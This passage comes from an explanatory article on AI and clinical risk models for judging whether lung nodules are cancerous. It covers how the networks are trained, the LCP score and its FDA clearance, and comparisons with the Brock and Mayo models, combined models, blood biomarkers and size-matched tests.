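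The Radboud software cuts out a cube 50 mm on each side and resamples it to 64 points in each direction, which gives about 262,000 brightness values. An 8 mm nodule fills only about 0.2% of this cube. The rest is nearby lung, vessels and sometimes chest wall, so the network can also use the nodule's surroundings.

Next, each convolution layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At every position, it multiplies each number in the filter by the brightness value beneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a row of six points crosses from lung, with brightness 0, into a nodule, with brightness 1, so the row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A filter with the weights −1, 0, 1 gives 0, 1, 1, 0 at its four positions, so it produces a signal only at the edge. Later layers apply new filters to the output of earlier ones, so they can detect combinations of edges and textures over a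 wider area. A final layer combines the results into one number between 0 and 1.

The Radboud system does this in two ways and averages the results. One network processes nine flat slices cut through the cube at different angles, and another processes the whole cube in three dimensions. The LCP software also combines several networks, in which each layer receives the output of all earlier layers.

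The network learns its filter weights from nodules whose diagnosis is known. It scores the nodules, and the computer measures how wrong the scores are. A common measure of error is −ln(p) for a cancer and −ln(1 − p) for a benign nodule, where p is the network's output. A cancer that scores 0.9 adds 0.1 to the total error, while one that scores 0.2 adds 1.6. The computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

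Training a network takes a lot of nodules. Venkadesh and colleagues used 16,077 from the NLST, of which 1,249 were malignant. The developers of the LCP network used a dataset of 15,693, according to ecancer's *Artificial intelligence can categorise cancer risk of lung nodules*. Because the NLST followed its participants, developers could train on actual diagnoses. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) points out that many other nodule programs were trained on radiologists' opinions instead. A network trained that way learns to reproduce the radiologists' judgments, including their mistakes.

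The NLST also has drawbacks as training data. Its participants were heavy smokers aged 55 to 74, and its scans are low-dose images from more than twenty years ago, so a network trained on them may do worse on people who never smoked or on scans made with other settings. Its predictions are also hard to check. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* (2025) argues that nobody knows which image features these networks use.

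### Sybil and radiomics

Sybil, a free, open-source network, takes the whole chest scan as input, so nobody has to mark a nodule. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 NLST scans to predict a patient's risk of lung cancer over the next one to six years. This could help a screening program decide when to scan someone again. But Sybil gives one score per patient, so if someone has three nodules, it does not tell the doctor which one to biopsy. Its accuracy also varies with the setting. Its one-year AUC was 0.89 among screening participants in *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction based on single low-dose chest computed tomography*, but 0.67 among hospital patients in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*.

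Radiomics is an older approach in which software computes measurements that people chose in advance, such as how round the nodule is and how much its brightness varies from point to point. A statistical model then combines them into a score. A neural network instead develops its own measurements during training. Radiomics also usually requires someone to outline the nodule, as in the LIBRA study, *Radiomics machine learning models for lung cancer early diagnosis* (2026). A model in that study that combined radiomics with clinical data had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for either nodule volume or clinical risk factors alone. Ye and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which radiomics models had a pooled AUC of about 0.91, but the studies had a high risk of bias.

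The names can be confusing because some researchers call neural networks "radiomic" too. For example, Vanderbilt University's *Radiomic ‘Stress Test’* (2025) evaluates the LCP score, which comes from a neural network, on nodules that doctors had already sent for biopsy.

### What an LCP score of 1 to 10 means

The LCP network's raw output runs from 0 to 1, and research papers often multiply it by 100. The commercial product converts the raw output to a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Beside the score, doctors see a chart showing what percentage of the nodules with each score in a reference database were cancer. The table gives those percentages, along with what Piskorski and colleagues found for the 422 nodules in Heidelberg.

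| LCP score | Cancer rate on the chart | Cancers in Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.2% to 0.8% | 0 of 136 |
| 4 | 2% | 3 of 42 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 4 of 51 |
| 6 | 15% | 6 of 44 |
| 7 | 34% | 13 of 33 |
| 8 | 64% | 21 of 45 |
| 9 | 84% | 19 of 27 |
| 10 | 93% | 39 of 44 |

*Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation of incidental pulmonary nodules* (Peters, Solomon and colleagues, 2023) used the American guideline's thresholds of 5% and 65% to classify scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 8 as intermediate and 9 or 10 as high. Piskorski and colleagues also counted 8 as high risk, because 64% is so close to the upper threshold. Including 8 raised the number of Heidelberg's 105 cancers in the high-risk group from 58 to 79, and the number of benign nodules in that group from 13 to 37.

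The percentages on the chart also assume a group in which 30% of nodules are cancer, according to Optellum's 2021 application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reproduced by Innolitics. Optellum also wrote there that the score "is not a probability of malignancy". If only 5% of nodules are cancer, the odds of cancer at every score are about one-eighth as high. A score of 8 would then mean a risk of about 18%, well inside the intermediate band, and even a 10 would mean about 62%.

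The FDA cleared the product in March 2021 for solid and part-solid nodules of 5 to 30 mm in people aged 35 or older. The clearance does not cover pure ground-glass nodules, patients with more than five nodules, or anyone who has had cancer in the past five years. It also excludes nodules found through screening, even though 95% of the training nodules came from screening.

In January 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a second product, RevealAI-Lung. It compares a nodule with NLST cases and gives a score from 0 to 1, which isn't a percentage risk either. It is for incidental nodules of 6 to 15 mm, and it can score ground-glass nodules and nodules on scans made with contrast dye.

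### How consistent the score is

AI always gives the same image the same score, but it may score a second scan of the same nodule differently. Peters and colleagues tested this on 196 lung cancers in 169 patients by adding noise to the scans to imitate lower radiation doses, then scoring each nodule again. At a quarter of the original dose, 13 nodules (7%) changed risk group. At a twentieth, 29 (15%) did, and 22 of those moved to a lower-risk group, which is the wrong direction for a cancer. The quarter-dose result is more relevant to ordinary practice, since a twentieth of the dose corresponds to an ultra-low-dose scan.

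These changes look small compared with the jump in a Mayo estimate when readers disagree about spiculation. A fairer test would be to scan the same patients twice and compare how much the network's score and a radiologist's Brock score change. Simulated noise also leaves out other differences between scans, such as how deeply the patient breathes in.

The software can't score every scan. Peters and colleagues had to drop 41 of their original 218 patients because the program rejected the images, for reasons such as missing or overly thick slices. A formula can still give an estimate in such cases, as long as a radiologist can describe the nodule.

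### The first tests against the formulas

Between 2020 and 2021, researchers published several comparisons in which a network and a formula scored the same nodules.

| Source of nodules | Network | Formula | Network's AUC | Formula's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University | LCP | Mayo | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Oxford | LCP | Mayo | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Three UK hospital trusts | LCP | Brock | 0.90 | 0.87 |
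| Danish screening trial | Radboud | Brock | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The Vanderbilt and Oxford results come from *Assessing the Accuracy of a Deep Learning Method to Risk Stratify Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules*, which Massion, Antic and colleagues published in 2020. The network's advantage was large at Oxford but smaller and less certain at Vanderbilt, where the confidence intervals were 0.75 to 0.91 for the network and 0.69 to 0.86 for the Mayo model.

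Massion and colleagues also counted how many nodules crossed the 5% and 65% risk thresholds when the network replaced the Mayo model. The net reclassification index at the 65% threshold was 0.34 at Vanderbilt and 0.30 at Oxford, and at the 5% threshold it was 0.33 and 0.58. They concluded that the network could correctly reclassify more than a third of cancers and benign nodules. This overstates the result if they calculated the index in the usual way, by adding the net proportion of cancers moved up to the net proportion of benign nodules moved down. An index of 0.34 could then mean 17% of each. Some of the gain may also come from poor calibration of the Mayo model, because recalibrating a model moves nodules across fixed thresholds.

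The network was better at ruling cancer out than at confirming it. Peters and colleagues report that in Massion's two groups of patients, it placed only 2% and 3% of cancers below the 5% risk threshold, but it placed only 36% and 70% above the 65% threshold.

Massion's coauthors included Timor Kadir, Optellum's chief science and technology officer, and other Optellum employees. Optellum staff also took part in the next test, a British study called IDEAL, which had public funding. It compared the LCP network with the Brock model. It included 1,397 solid nodules of 5 to 15 mm from 1,187 patients at hospitals in Oxford, Leeds and Nottingham, and 234 of the nodules were cancer.

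The network had an AUC of 89.6%, compared with 86.8% for the Brock model. The confidence intervals overlap, but a paired bootstrap gave a p-value below 0.005, so the modest 2.8-point advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

The network's advantage was more striking when the scores were used to rule out cancer. Using NLST nodules held back from training, the researchers chose a threshold for each score that missed no cancers, then applied both thresholds unchanged to the British nodules. The network missed one cancer and Brock missed six, while ruling out similar shares of benign nodules (28% and 29%). Advocates can fairly call this a sixfold difference, but the researchers had deliberately included extra cancers, so the absolute difference would be much smaller in practice. If 5% of nodules were cancer, the same miss rates would mean about one fewer missed cancer for every 1,000 nodules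 with the network.

The gap in AUC grew when the researchers removed small lymph nodes, which radiologists can often recognize as harmless without a score. The network then reached 86.4% and the Brock model 81.1%. Doctors need the most help with the nodules that remained, so this result supports the case for AI better than the result for all nodules does.

The test excluded some nodules that were difficult for the network. The researchers dropped 159 nodules, 30 of them cancerous, because the scans used a lot of contrast dye, which earlier work had shown could make the network give small cancers low scores. They dropped another 27, including one cancer, for being too close to the edge of the image. The comparison is therefore fair for scans the network can handle, but a clinic would need another method for the rest.

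Venkadesh and colleagues tested the Radboud network on 883 nodules from the Danish trial, 65 of them malignant. Its advantage over the Brock model was barely significant (p = 0.046). They also compared it with 11 clinicians on smaller sets of nodules. The network had an AUC of 0.96 and the thoracic radiologists 0.90, which was not a significant difference. Most of the clinicians did not suspect one 15 mm part-solid cancer that the network scored as malignant. The network's AUC fell to 0.86 when the benign nodules were the same size as the cancers, which suggests that size accounts for part of its success.

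A more recent comparison comes from Piskorski and colleagues, who work at university hospitals rather than at Optellum. In Heidelberg, the LCP score had an AUC of 0.92 and ranked nodules better than the Brock model. At the 5% threshold, it flagged 102 of the 105 cancers, compared with 96 for Brock, and 142 of the 317 benign nodules, compared with 113 for Brock. Switching from Brock to the LCP score would therefore have caught six more cancers and raised 29 more false alarms. Lowering the Brock threshold would also have caught more cancers, so the higher AUC is better evidence for the LCP score than the six extra cancers are.

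### Pooling the tests

One research team combined 20 studies published up to April 2023 that tested imaging AI on patients from outside its training data. The studies covered 10,128 nodules, 2,126 of them malignant. The table shows the pooled results.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging AI | 0.90 | 88% | 77% |
| Doctors | 0.85 | 76% | 80% |
| Clinical risk models | 0.74 | 65% | 73% |

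The 16-point gap between AI and the formulas is far larger than the 3-to-10-point gaps in the four comparisons above, and it is less trustworthy. Not every study tested every method, so the pooled figures for AI and for the formulas come from different sets of nodules. The studies also used different thresholds, and their results varied so widely that the confidence interval for the formulas' sensitivity runs from 28% to 90%. Almost all of the studies were retrospective, and none was a randomized trial. *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* (2026) cites smaller gains from a systematic review, with sensitivity 11.6% higher for AI and specificity 7 to 14% higher. The evidence that AI is more accurate is convincing, since it usually did better when both methods scored the same nodules. Those paired comparisons are a better guide to the size of its advantage than the pooled figures.

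### Using earlier scans

Doctors rely heavily on nodule growth, but most networks use a single scan. Venkadesh's group later trained a network that uses an earlier scan as well as the current one. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using AI with prior LDCT exams improves lung nodule assessment* (2023), the researchers trained it on 10,508 NLST nodules and tested it on 129 nodules from the Danish trial and 126 from an Italian one. About a third of the nodules in each test were malignant.

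| | Danish nodules | Italian nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Network with two scans | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Network with one scan | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Brock model | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The earlier scan added five or six points to the network's AUC. The gap between the networks and the Brock model is harder to interpret. The Brock model had reached an AUC of 0.90 on the full set of Danish nodules, so the researchers must have used a much harder selection here. It also doesn't account for growth, so a formula that did would be a fairer comparison.

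Another approach is to apply an existing network to each scan and follow the score over time. In *Longitudinal lung cancer prediction convolutional neural network model* (2023), Paez, Kammer and colleagues did this with the LCP score in 80 patients who had at least three scans. On the first scan, the 32 cancers had a median score of 36 out of 100 and the 48 benign nodules had a median of 17, a difference that could be due to chance. The benign nodules' scores then stayed about level, while the cancers' scores rose. At the average rate of increase, a cancer that started at 36 would reach about 53 after a year.

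Paez and colleagues also built a model that used all of a patient's scores and how fast they were changing. For patients followed for two years, its AUC for predicting cancer in the next 12 months was 0.86, compared with 0.76 using only the latest score. They had no separate group of patients to test the model on. They also compared the trend with a single score, not with the nodule's growth in millimeters, so rising scores may add little to what a doctor learns from measuring that growth.

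Nodules that first appear between screening rounds are harder to assess because they have a shorter history. Aslani, Alluri and colleagues (2024) developed a network for these nodules in *Enhancing cancer prediction in challenging screen-detected incident lung nodules*. *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* reports its AUC as 0.88, about the same as that of radiologists.

### Newer systems that also find the nodule

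Networks that score individual nodules usually need a doctor to mark each nodule first. Bodard and colleagues describe a system from the French company Median Technologies that finds and scores nodules in one process. They tested it on 2,065 NLST patients against several older methods. Its AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a network from Google (Ardila and colleagues), 0.94 for Sybil and 0.94 for the Brock model. Thirteen of the 15 authors work for Median.

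The Brock model, a free formula, did about as well as Sybil on these patients, although it needed radiologists to find and describe the nodules. Its AUC was only 0.83 when Schroeder and colleagues tested it on NLST patients after removing many of the easy benign nodules. Much of a high AUC in the NLST can therefore come from the choice of patients.

Median's system also had an advantage in this test because its developers had trained it on other patients from the same trial. In a separate group of 273 patients, its AUC was 0.945. The AUC was 0.97 for the Americans in that group but 0.87 for the Europeans, all of whom had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition common in smokers. The system also did less well on small cancers attached to the lining of the lung. Of the 19 cancers under 10 mm in the NLST test set, four scored below the system's threshold, and three of those four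 were attached to the lining.

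## The case for combining the two

Neither kind of score uses everything a doctor can find out about a nodule. A scan does not show an earlier cancer or a family history, and a clinical formula does not include the texture inside a nodule. Supporters of combined models argue that each score can correct some of the other's errors. For example, imaging AI may give a low score to a small, smooth nodule in a patient with an earlier cancer, but the Mayo model multiplies the odds of cancer by 3.8 for that history. If someone who never smoked has a smooth nodule whose interior looks like a cancer's, the Mayo estimate will be low, and only the AI score can raise the combined estimate.

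Combining the two scores helps only if they make different mistakes. Both rely heavily on the nodule's size and edge, so they will often be wrong about the same nodules. Clinical facts predict cancer weakly without information from the scan. In *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations* (2026), a model with seven clinical inputs and no image had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.67 among NLST participants. Some of these facts, such as heavy smoking, may also have effects that are visible on the scan. Li (2025), in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*, noted that combining clinical facts with imaging AI had beaten either alone, but "with limited validation".

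### How to combine them

The most transparent method is to add the AI score to a logistic regression like the Mayo model. Researchers use nodules with known diagnoses to fit weights for the clinical facts and the AI score together. A doctor can then calculate a new patient's probability of cancer as with the Mayo model. Researchers at Vanderbilt University tried a combination with the LCP score on nodules already sent for biopsy.

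A neural network can also take in the image and the clinical facts together. Its early layers turn the image into a list of numbers, and a later step combines that list with the patient's age, smoking history and other clinical facts. *Lung Cancer Detection using Co-learning from Chest CT Images and Clinical Demographics* (2019) used a random forest for the later step, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Unlike a basic regression, which gives each input the same weight for every patient, such a model can learn that a feature means different things in different patients, for example that a hazy nodule is more worrying in an older person. Learning these patterns requires more training cases, though, and the 2019 paper lists its small number of scans as its main limitation.

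Missing information is a practical problem for any combined model. The Heidelberg researchers, for instance, had no family history for almost half their patients. *Deep Multi-path Network Integrating Incomplete Biomarker and Chest CT Data* (2020) describes a network with a separate path for each type of data, so it can still make a prediction from one type alone. Only 383 of the 1,291 people in its dataset had a scan, clinical data and blood markers.

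A doctor who has only the two finished scores can start with the clinical probability and update it with the AI result. The Herder model uses a PET scan result in much the same way. Alternatively, the doctor can act only when the scores agree, for example by sending a patient to surgery only if both are high. This reduces false alarms but delays treatment for any cancer with only one high score.

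### Counting the same evidence twice

The update is easy to do by hand. The Mayo model gave the 65-year-old former smoker with a smooth 15 mm nodule a 31% risk, which is odds of 0.31/0.69, or 0.45. Suppose the AI gives a result that is three times as common in cancers as in benign nodules. The doctor multiplies the odds by three to get 1.35, which is a risk of 1.35/2.35, or 57%.

A doctor could work out this multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, from the chart that comes with the LCP score. The chart uses an assumed cancer rate of 30%, or odds of 0.43. Nodules that score 8 have a 64% cancer rate, or odds of 1.78, so a score of 8 multiplies the odds by about 4.1. A score of 7 multiplies them by only 1.2.

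But 57% is probably too high. Multiplying the odds by three is correct only if the AI result is independent of the clinical score, both among cancers and among benign nodules. The two are not independent, because both depend on the nodule's size, edge and, to some extent, location. The Mayo model has already raised this patient's risk because the nodule is 15 mm across and in an upper lobe. If the AI result is high partly because of the nodule's size, the update counts size twice.

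In a hypothetical group of 145 patients, all with a 31% Mayo risk, 45 have cancer and 100 have benign nodules.

| Assumption about the AI | Cancers with a high result | Benign nodules with a high result | Risk after a high result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as common in cancers, as among nodules in general | 27 of 45 | 20 of 100 | 57% |
| 1.5 times as common, because these benign nodules also look suspicious | 27 of 45 | 40 of 100 | 40% |

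The threefold ratio comes from all kinds of nodules, including tiny benign ones that any score would rate as harmless. Among patients whose clinical risk is already about 31%, the benign nodules are larger and more suspicious, so the AI gives more of them high results. The multiplier should come from these patients. When both scores are low, the same mistake can make a nodule seem safer than it is.

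A joint regression avoids this by estimating what each input adds when the others stay the same. On the Mayo model's scale, the patient's total was −0.80. Tripling the odds adds the natural logarithm of three, 1.10, to that total. A regression would multiply the 1.10 by a weight fitted to real patients. If the invented group were typical and the clinical part of the formula stayed the same, that weight would be 0.37, and the total would be −0.39, which gives the correct 40%. In practice, the regression would also reduce the weights for diameter and spiculation, because the AI score already covers part of what they measure.

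Hunter, Chen and colleagues (2022) found this overlap in *A radiomics-based decision support tool improves lung cancer diagnosis*, which developed a radiomics score for nodules of 15 to 30 mm. In their training scans, the Brock score was a significant predictor of cancer on its own (p < 0.001), but not once the regression also included the radiomics score, the Herder score and a few other clinical variables (p = 0.63).

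A joint regression requires patients with both scores and a known diagnosis, and its weights may not suit another clinic. If two inputs are nearly the same, the regression can't reliably separate their effects. Hunter and colleagues therefore removed the PET result as a separate input, because the Herder score already includes it.

### How much a second score can add

A simple statistical model shows how overlap limits the benefit. Suppose each score follows a bell curve among cancers and another of the same width among benign nodules. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances between the centers of the two curves for each score, measured in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores within each group. The best weighted sum of the two scores then has a separation D, where

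D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a separation of 1.19, and an AUC of 0.90 to 1.81. The table shows the result of combining a clinical model with an AUC of 0.80 and an AI with an AUC of 0.90.

| Correlation between the scores | AUC of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.937 |
| 0.3 | 0.914 |
| 0.5 | 0.904 |
| 0.66 | 0.900 |

At a correlation of 0.66, the clinical model adds nothing to the AI, even though it is fairly good by itself. The AI would still add ten points to the clinical model. A combined model therefore nearly always looks impressive compared with its weaker part, and the harder test is whether it beats the stronger one.

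### Tests of scans and clinical facts together

*Radiomics machine learning models for lung cancer early diagnosis* (Hunter, Ratnakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons from the LIBRA study. The researchers collected 2,071 scans from seven British hospitals, covering 1,026 patients with nodules of 5 to 30 mm found outside screening. Software took 107 measurements of each nodule, and the researchers kept the 42 that stayed stable when a patient had a second scan or another reader outlined the nodule. They condensed these into 20 inputs for a logistic regression.

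| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nodule volume | 0.87 |
| Clinical facts and the reader's description | 0.87 |
| Radiomics | 0.91 |
| Radiomics, clinical facts and the reader's description | 0.92 |

Adding radiomics to clinical facts raised the AUC by five points, while adding clinical facts to the radiomics score raised it by one. By the formula above, these results fit a correlation of about 0.6 between the two scores, so the image already contains most of what the clinical facts contribute. The researchers wrote that it was unclear whether the modest overall improvement would matter to patients.

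The LIBRA models have not been tested on patients from outside the study. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the model on nine-tenths of the patients, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every patient has been in a test group. No model is tested on patients used to fit it, but all the patients come from the same seven hospitals.

That matters here because the radiomics model includes a term for each hospital. In the model, a patient at a hospital one standard deviation above the average has about eight times the odds of cancer of a similar patient at an average hospital. One of the seven hospitals, a cancer center, contributed only malignant nodules, while at another 10% of patients had cancer, so knowing the hospital helps to rank the patients. A new hospital would have no such term. When the researchers left out one hospital at a time and tested the models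 there, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.91.

The researchers also warned against using the radiomics model with the usual 10% and 20% risk thresholds. They report a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100% at both, and explain that all the patients in those groups had benign nodules. These figures seem to conflict with the model's reported net benefit at the 10% threshold, which was 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the Brock score. Net benefit rises with each cancer a rule flags and falls with each false alarm, so a rule with a sensitivity of 0% could not have a net benefit above zero. In any case, a hospital could not safely apply the British guideline's 10% threshold to this model without checking it first. The researchers suggest a cutoff of about 32%, chosen from their own data, which gave a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 80%.

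An earlier and larger study made only the easier comparison, between a combined model and a clinical one. In *Radiomics analysis to predict pulmonary nodule malignancy using machine learning approaches*, Warkentin, Al-Sawaihey and colleagues (2024) used 16,797 nodules from four screening studies, 513 of them malignant. Their regression model combined 642 radiomic measurements with nine facts about each patient and reduced the weights of the less useful inputs, many to zero. In patients held back from training, its AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the Brock model.

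That is good evidence that the combined model beats Brock in people like these, although the test patients came from the same four studies as the training patients. It does not show that the nine patient facts helped, and with only 107 cancers in the test set, a small benefit from them would have been hard to detect. In the editorial *Decoding pulmonary nodules*, Jacobs, who works at the Dutch center that developed the Radboud network, pointed out that neural networks had matched or beaten the Brock model without using any of these facts, and called for direct comparisons between the published models.

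A smaller study, *Quantitative Imaging features Improve Discrimination of Malignancy in Pulmonary nodules*, describes radiomics models built on 244 NLST participants and tested on another 235. Adding clinical data did not significantly improve the models' AUC, according to the review *Radiomics and artificial intelligence for risk stratification of pulmonary nodules*. Using more types of image feature did not always help either. The best model that used features unrelated to size had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the best model that used every type.

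In their developers' tests, networks that combine images and clinical facts have done better than networks that use only one. The 2019 co-learning network beat its image-only and clinical-only versions. The network designed for missing data did too, both in cross-validation and in 99 outside patients. *Cancer Risk Estimation Combining Lung Screening CT with Clinical Data Elements* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result for a network that reads the whole scan, which also beat the Brock model. That network was developed on the NLST and tested on Vanderbilt's own screening program, whose participants enrolled more than a decade later. These are the right comparisons, and they support combining the data. But clinical facts have more room to help when the image network is weak, so the benefit might be smaller with a stronger one.

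A gain from another source can also easily be mistaken for a gain from clinical data. *CSF-Net* (2025) describes a network that combines clinical data with two scans of a nodule taken at different times. The paper reports that clinical data raised accuracy by 12.8 points, especially with the later scan. But 12.8 points is also the difference between two of its models, one using the earlier scan (73.1%) and the other using the later one (85.9%). Both models included clinical data, so the gain probably came from the later scan.

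### When the clinical score is in the middle

A second score is most useful when the first leaves the doctor unsure, so average accuracy may be the wrong measure. Hunter, Chen and colleagues designed their tool for patients with a Herder risk of 10% to 70%, for whom the British guideline allows options from monitoring to surgery. Among these patients, the tool recommends earlier treatment for those with a high radiomics score.

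In the study's test set, 136 scans of solid nodules had a Herder risk of at least 10%. Of these, 96 showed cancer and 40 showed benign nodules. The published counts can be used to compare several rules for sending patients to early treatment.

| Rule | Cancers flagged | Benign nodules flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Herder above 70% | 74 | 23 |
| Herder above 70% and a high radiomics score | 69 | 12 |
| Herder above 70%, or 10% to 70% with a high radiomics score | 92 | 25 |
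| Herder of 10% or more | 96 | 40 |

Requiring both the Herder and radiomics scores to be high would have spared 11 benign nodules from early treatment but delayed treatment of five cancers. The researchers' rule would have flagged 18 more cancers and two more benign nodules than the Herder score alone. Lowering the Herder threshold to 10% would have flagged 22 more cancers but also 17 more benign nodules. On these figures, radiomics was good at picking out the cancers among the uncertain cases.

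The counts also show why a single multiplier can mislead. Among nodules with a Herder risk of 10% to 70%, a high radiomics score was about seven times as common in cancers as in benign nodules. Above 70%, it was only 1.8 times as common, because about half of the benign nodules also scored high. A doctor who used the overall ratio of 2.6 would have adjusted the risk too little in the first group and too much in the second. A basic joint regression would have the same problem, since it applies one multiplier to everyone. But these groups are small, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

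The rest of the study is less favorable to combining the scores. Across all 252 test scans, a regression with radiomics and clinical facts had an AUC of 0.82, no better than the 0.83 for radiomics alone. Models that combined radiomics with the Herder score did not significantly outperform the Herder score alone. The researchers also treated missing PET scans as negative, and 31% of the test scans had no PET result. This would have lowered some cancers' Herder scores and moved them into the uncertain group, where detecting them counted as a benefit of the radiomics score. On 151 nodules from public image collections, the radiomics score had an AUC of 0.75, but the researchers did not report testing the combined rule on them. The LIBRA study can't serve as an independent check, because 502 of its 1,026 patients had already taken part in this one.

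### Adding a blood test

Evidence from outside the scan and the patient's history can also reduce the overlap. Some lung cancers release a protein fragment called CYFRA 21-1 into the blood. In *Integrated Biomarkers for the Management of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules*, Kammer and colleagues (2021) built a model that combines this marker with clinical facts and a radiomics score. They trained it on 170 patients and tested it on 286 from three other groups.

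The combined model's AUC was 0.124 higher than the Mayo model's (confidence interval 0.091 to 0.156). This large gain was measured on new patients, but it is unclear how much of it came from the blood test, because imaging AI alone had already beaten the Mayo model's AUC by 0.06 to 0.10 at Vanderbilt and Oxford. The researchers also recalibrated the final version on all 456 patients, which left no separate group for checking its predicted risks.

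Kammer and colleagues used medical records to estimate how the model might have changed care for patients at intermediate risk, assuming that doctors had followed its score. The share of patients with benign nodules who had an invasive procedure would have fallen from 62.9% to 50.6%, and the median time to diagnose a cancer would have fallen from 60 days to 21.

Later work added other markers. *Improving malignancy risk prediction of indeterminate pulmonary nodules* (2022) used samples from 338 patients and found that the strongest predictors were age, a radiomics score, CYFRA 21-1 and CEA, another protein that many cancers release. A logistic regression with these inputs had an AUC of 0.76, and a random forest, a more flexible method, did no better at 0.73. The main comparison was again with the Mayo model.

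*Improving lung cancer diagnosis with cancer, fungal, and imaging biomarkers* (Marmor et al., 2023) combined the Mayo score with radiomics, CYFRA 21-1 and blood antibodies to histoplasmosis, a fungal infection common in parts of the United States. Histoplasmosis leaves nodules that can look like cancer on both CT and PET. The antibodies can reveal the infection, which neither the Mayo model nor a scan can do directly. The combined model had an AUC of 0.80 in 281 patients, compared with 0.72 for the Mayo score alone. The researchers corrected statistically for having fitted and tested the model on the same patients, but this is weaker evidence than a test on new ones.

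The best evidence that a blood test adds information comes from PulmoSeek Plus, which combines clinical and imaging information with chemical marks on DNA fragments in the blood. *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules* reports an AUC of 0.90 for the combined model, compared with 0.85 for the separate models. In the bell-curve model, a gain of that size implies a correlation of only about 0.3, half the figure for LIBRA. The test flagged 98% of cancers but cleared only half of the benign nodules, so it works better for ruling cancer out than for deciding whom to operate on.

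These tests are still some way from routine use. Ye and colleagues expect blood markers to supplement imaging and clinical risk estimates rather than replace them. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification*, report that the tests on sale lack guideline support and have little evidence of clinical benefit. They note that doctors rarely use existing risk calculators, which they find cumbersome. A model that needs a scan upload, a patient history and a blood sample would take more work. Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center's *A Combined Biomarker Model for Risk Stratification of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules* is an observational study of the model from Kammer and colleagues in patients with nodules of 8 to 30 mm. It will estimate how useful the model would be compared with the Mayo model and set up procedures for a randomized trial.

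## How much does AI add beyond nodule size?

Cancers are usually larger than benign nodules, so any score that rises with size will rank a mixed group of nodules fairly well. In the NLST scans that Bodard and colleagues used, diameter alone had an AUC of 0.83 and volume alone had an AUC of 0.88. An AI with an AUC of 0.90 may therefore have learned a lot about what cancers look like, or its score may mostly reflect nodule size.

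The Brock model may also add little beyond nodule size. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* (van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues, 2017) compared 62 cancers from the Danish screening trial with 120 randomly selected benign nodules. The full Brock model had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.918 for its size term alone, so the other eight inputs together added 0.014.

### Comparing nodules of the same size

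Researchers can take size out of the comparison by picking benign nodules that are the same sizes as the cancers. Diameter then can't separate the two groups, so its AUC falls to about 0.5. A score that still ranks the cancers higher must reflect information other than diameter.

van Riel and colleagues also tried this, with 118 benign nodules closer in size to the cancers. The Brock model's AUC fell to 0.71 and that of size alone to 0.69. Size alone stayed well above 0.5 because the matching was imperfect, and the cancers were still 3 mm larger on average. Eleven doctors who rated the same nodules by eye did better than the formula, with their average AUC falling only from 0.91 to 0.82.

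A scan shows useful signs of cancer besides size. Most readers saw a well-defined border on 16% of the cancers and 55% of the size-matched benign nodules. They saw distortion of the surrounding lung around 23% of the cancers and 6% of the benign nodules. The Brock model has no input for either sign.

The Radboud network seems to use this kind of information about as well as specialists do. On another size-matched set from the Danish trial, Venkadesh and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.82 for thoracic radiologists, but the difference was not significant. Size matching also explains why the Brock model did so badly in the team's later test of a network that uses earlier scans. *Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2023) reports that the benign nodules in both test sets were the same size as the cancers.

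### A test on three European screening trials

*External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk* (Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests. The researchers ran the Radboud network on the first scans of 4,146 participants (median age 58, 78% men) in the Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials. They compared the network with the Brock model on all the nodules, on those of 5 to 15 mm, and on a size-matched set with two benign nodules for each cancer.

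| Nodules | Cancers counted | Network's AUC | Brock's AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (180 cancers, 7,614 benign) | Diagnosed within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| | Diagnosed within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| | All | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 5 to 15 mm (129 cancers, 2,086 benign) | Diagnosed within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 | Below 0.05 |
| | Diagnosed within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 | Below 0.05 |
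| | All | 0.90 | 0.86 | Below 0.05 |
| Size-matched (180 cancers, 360 benign) | All | 0.79 | 0.60 | Below 0.01 |

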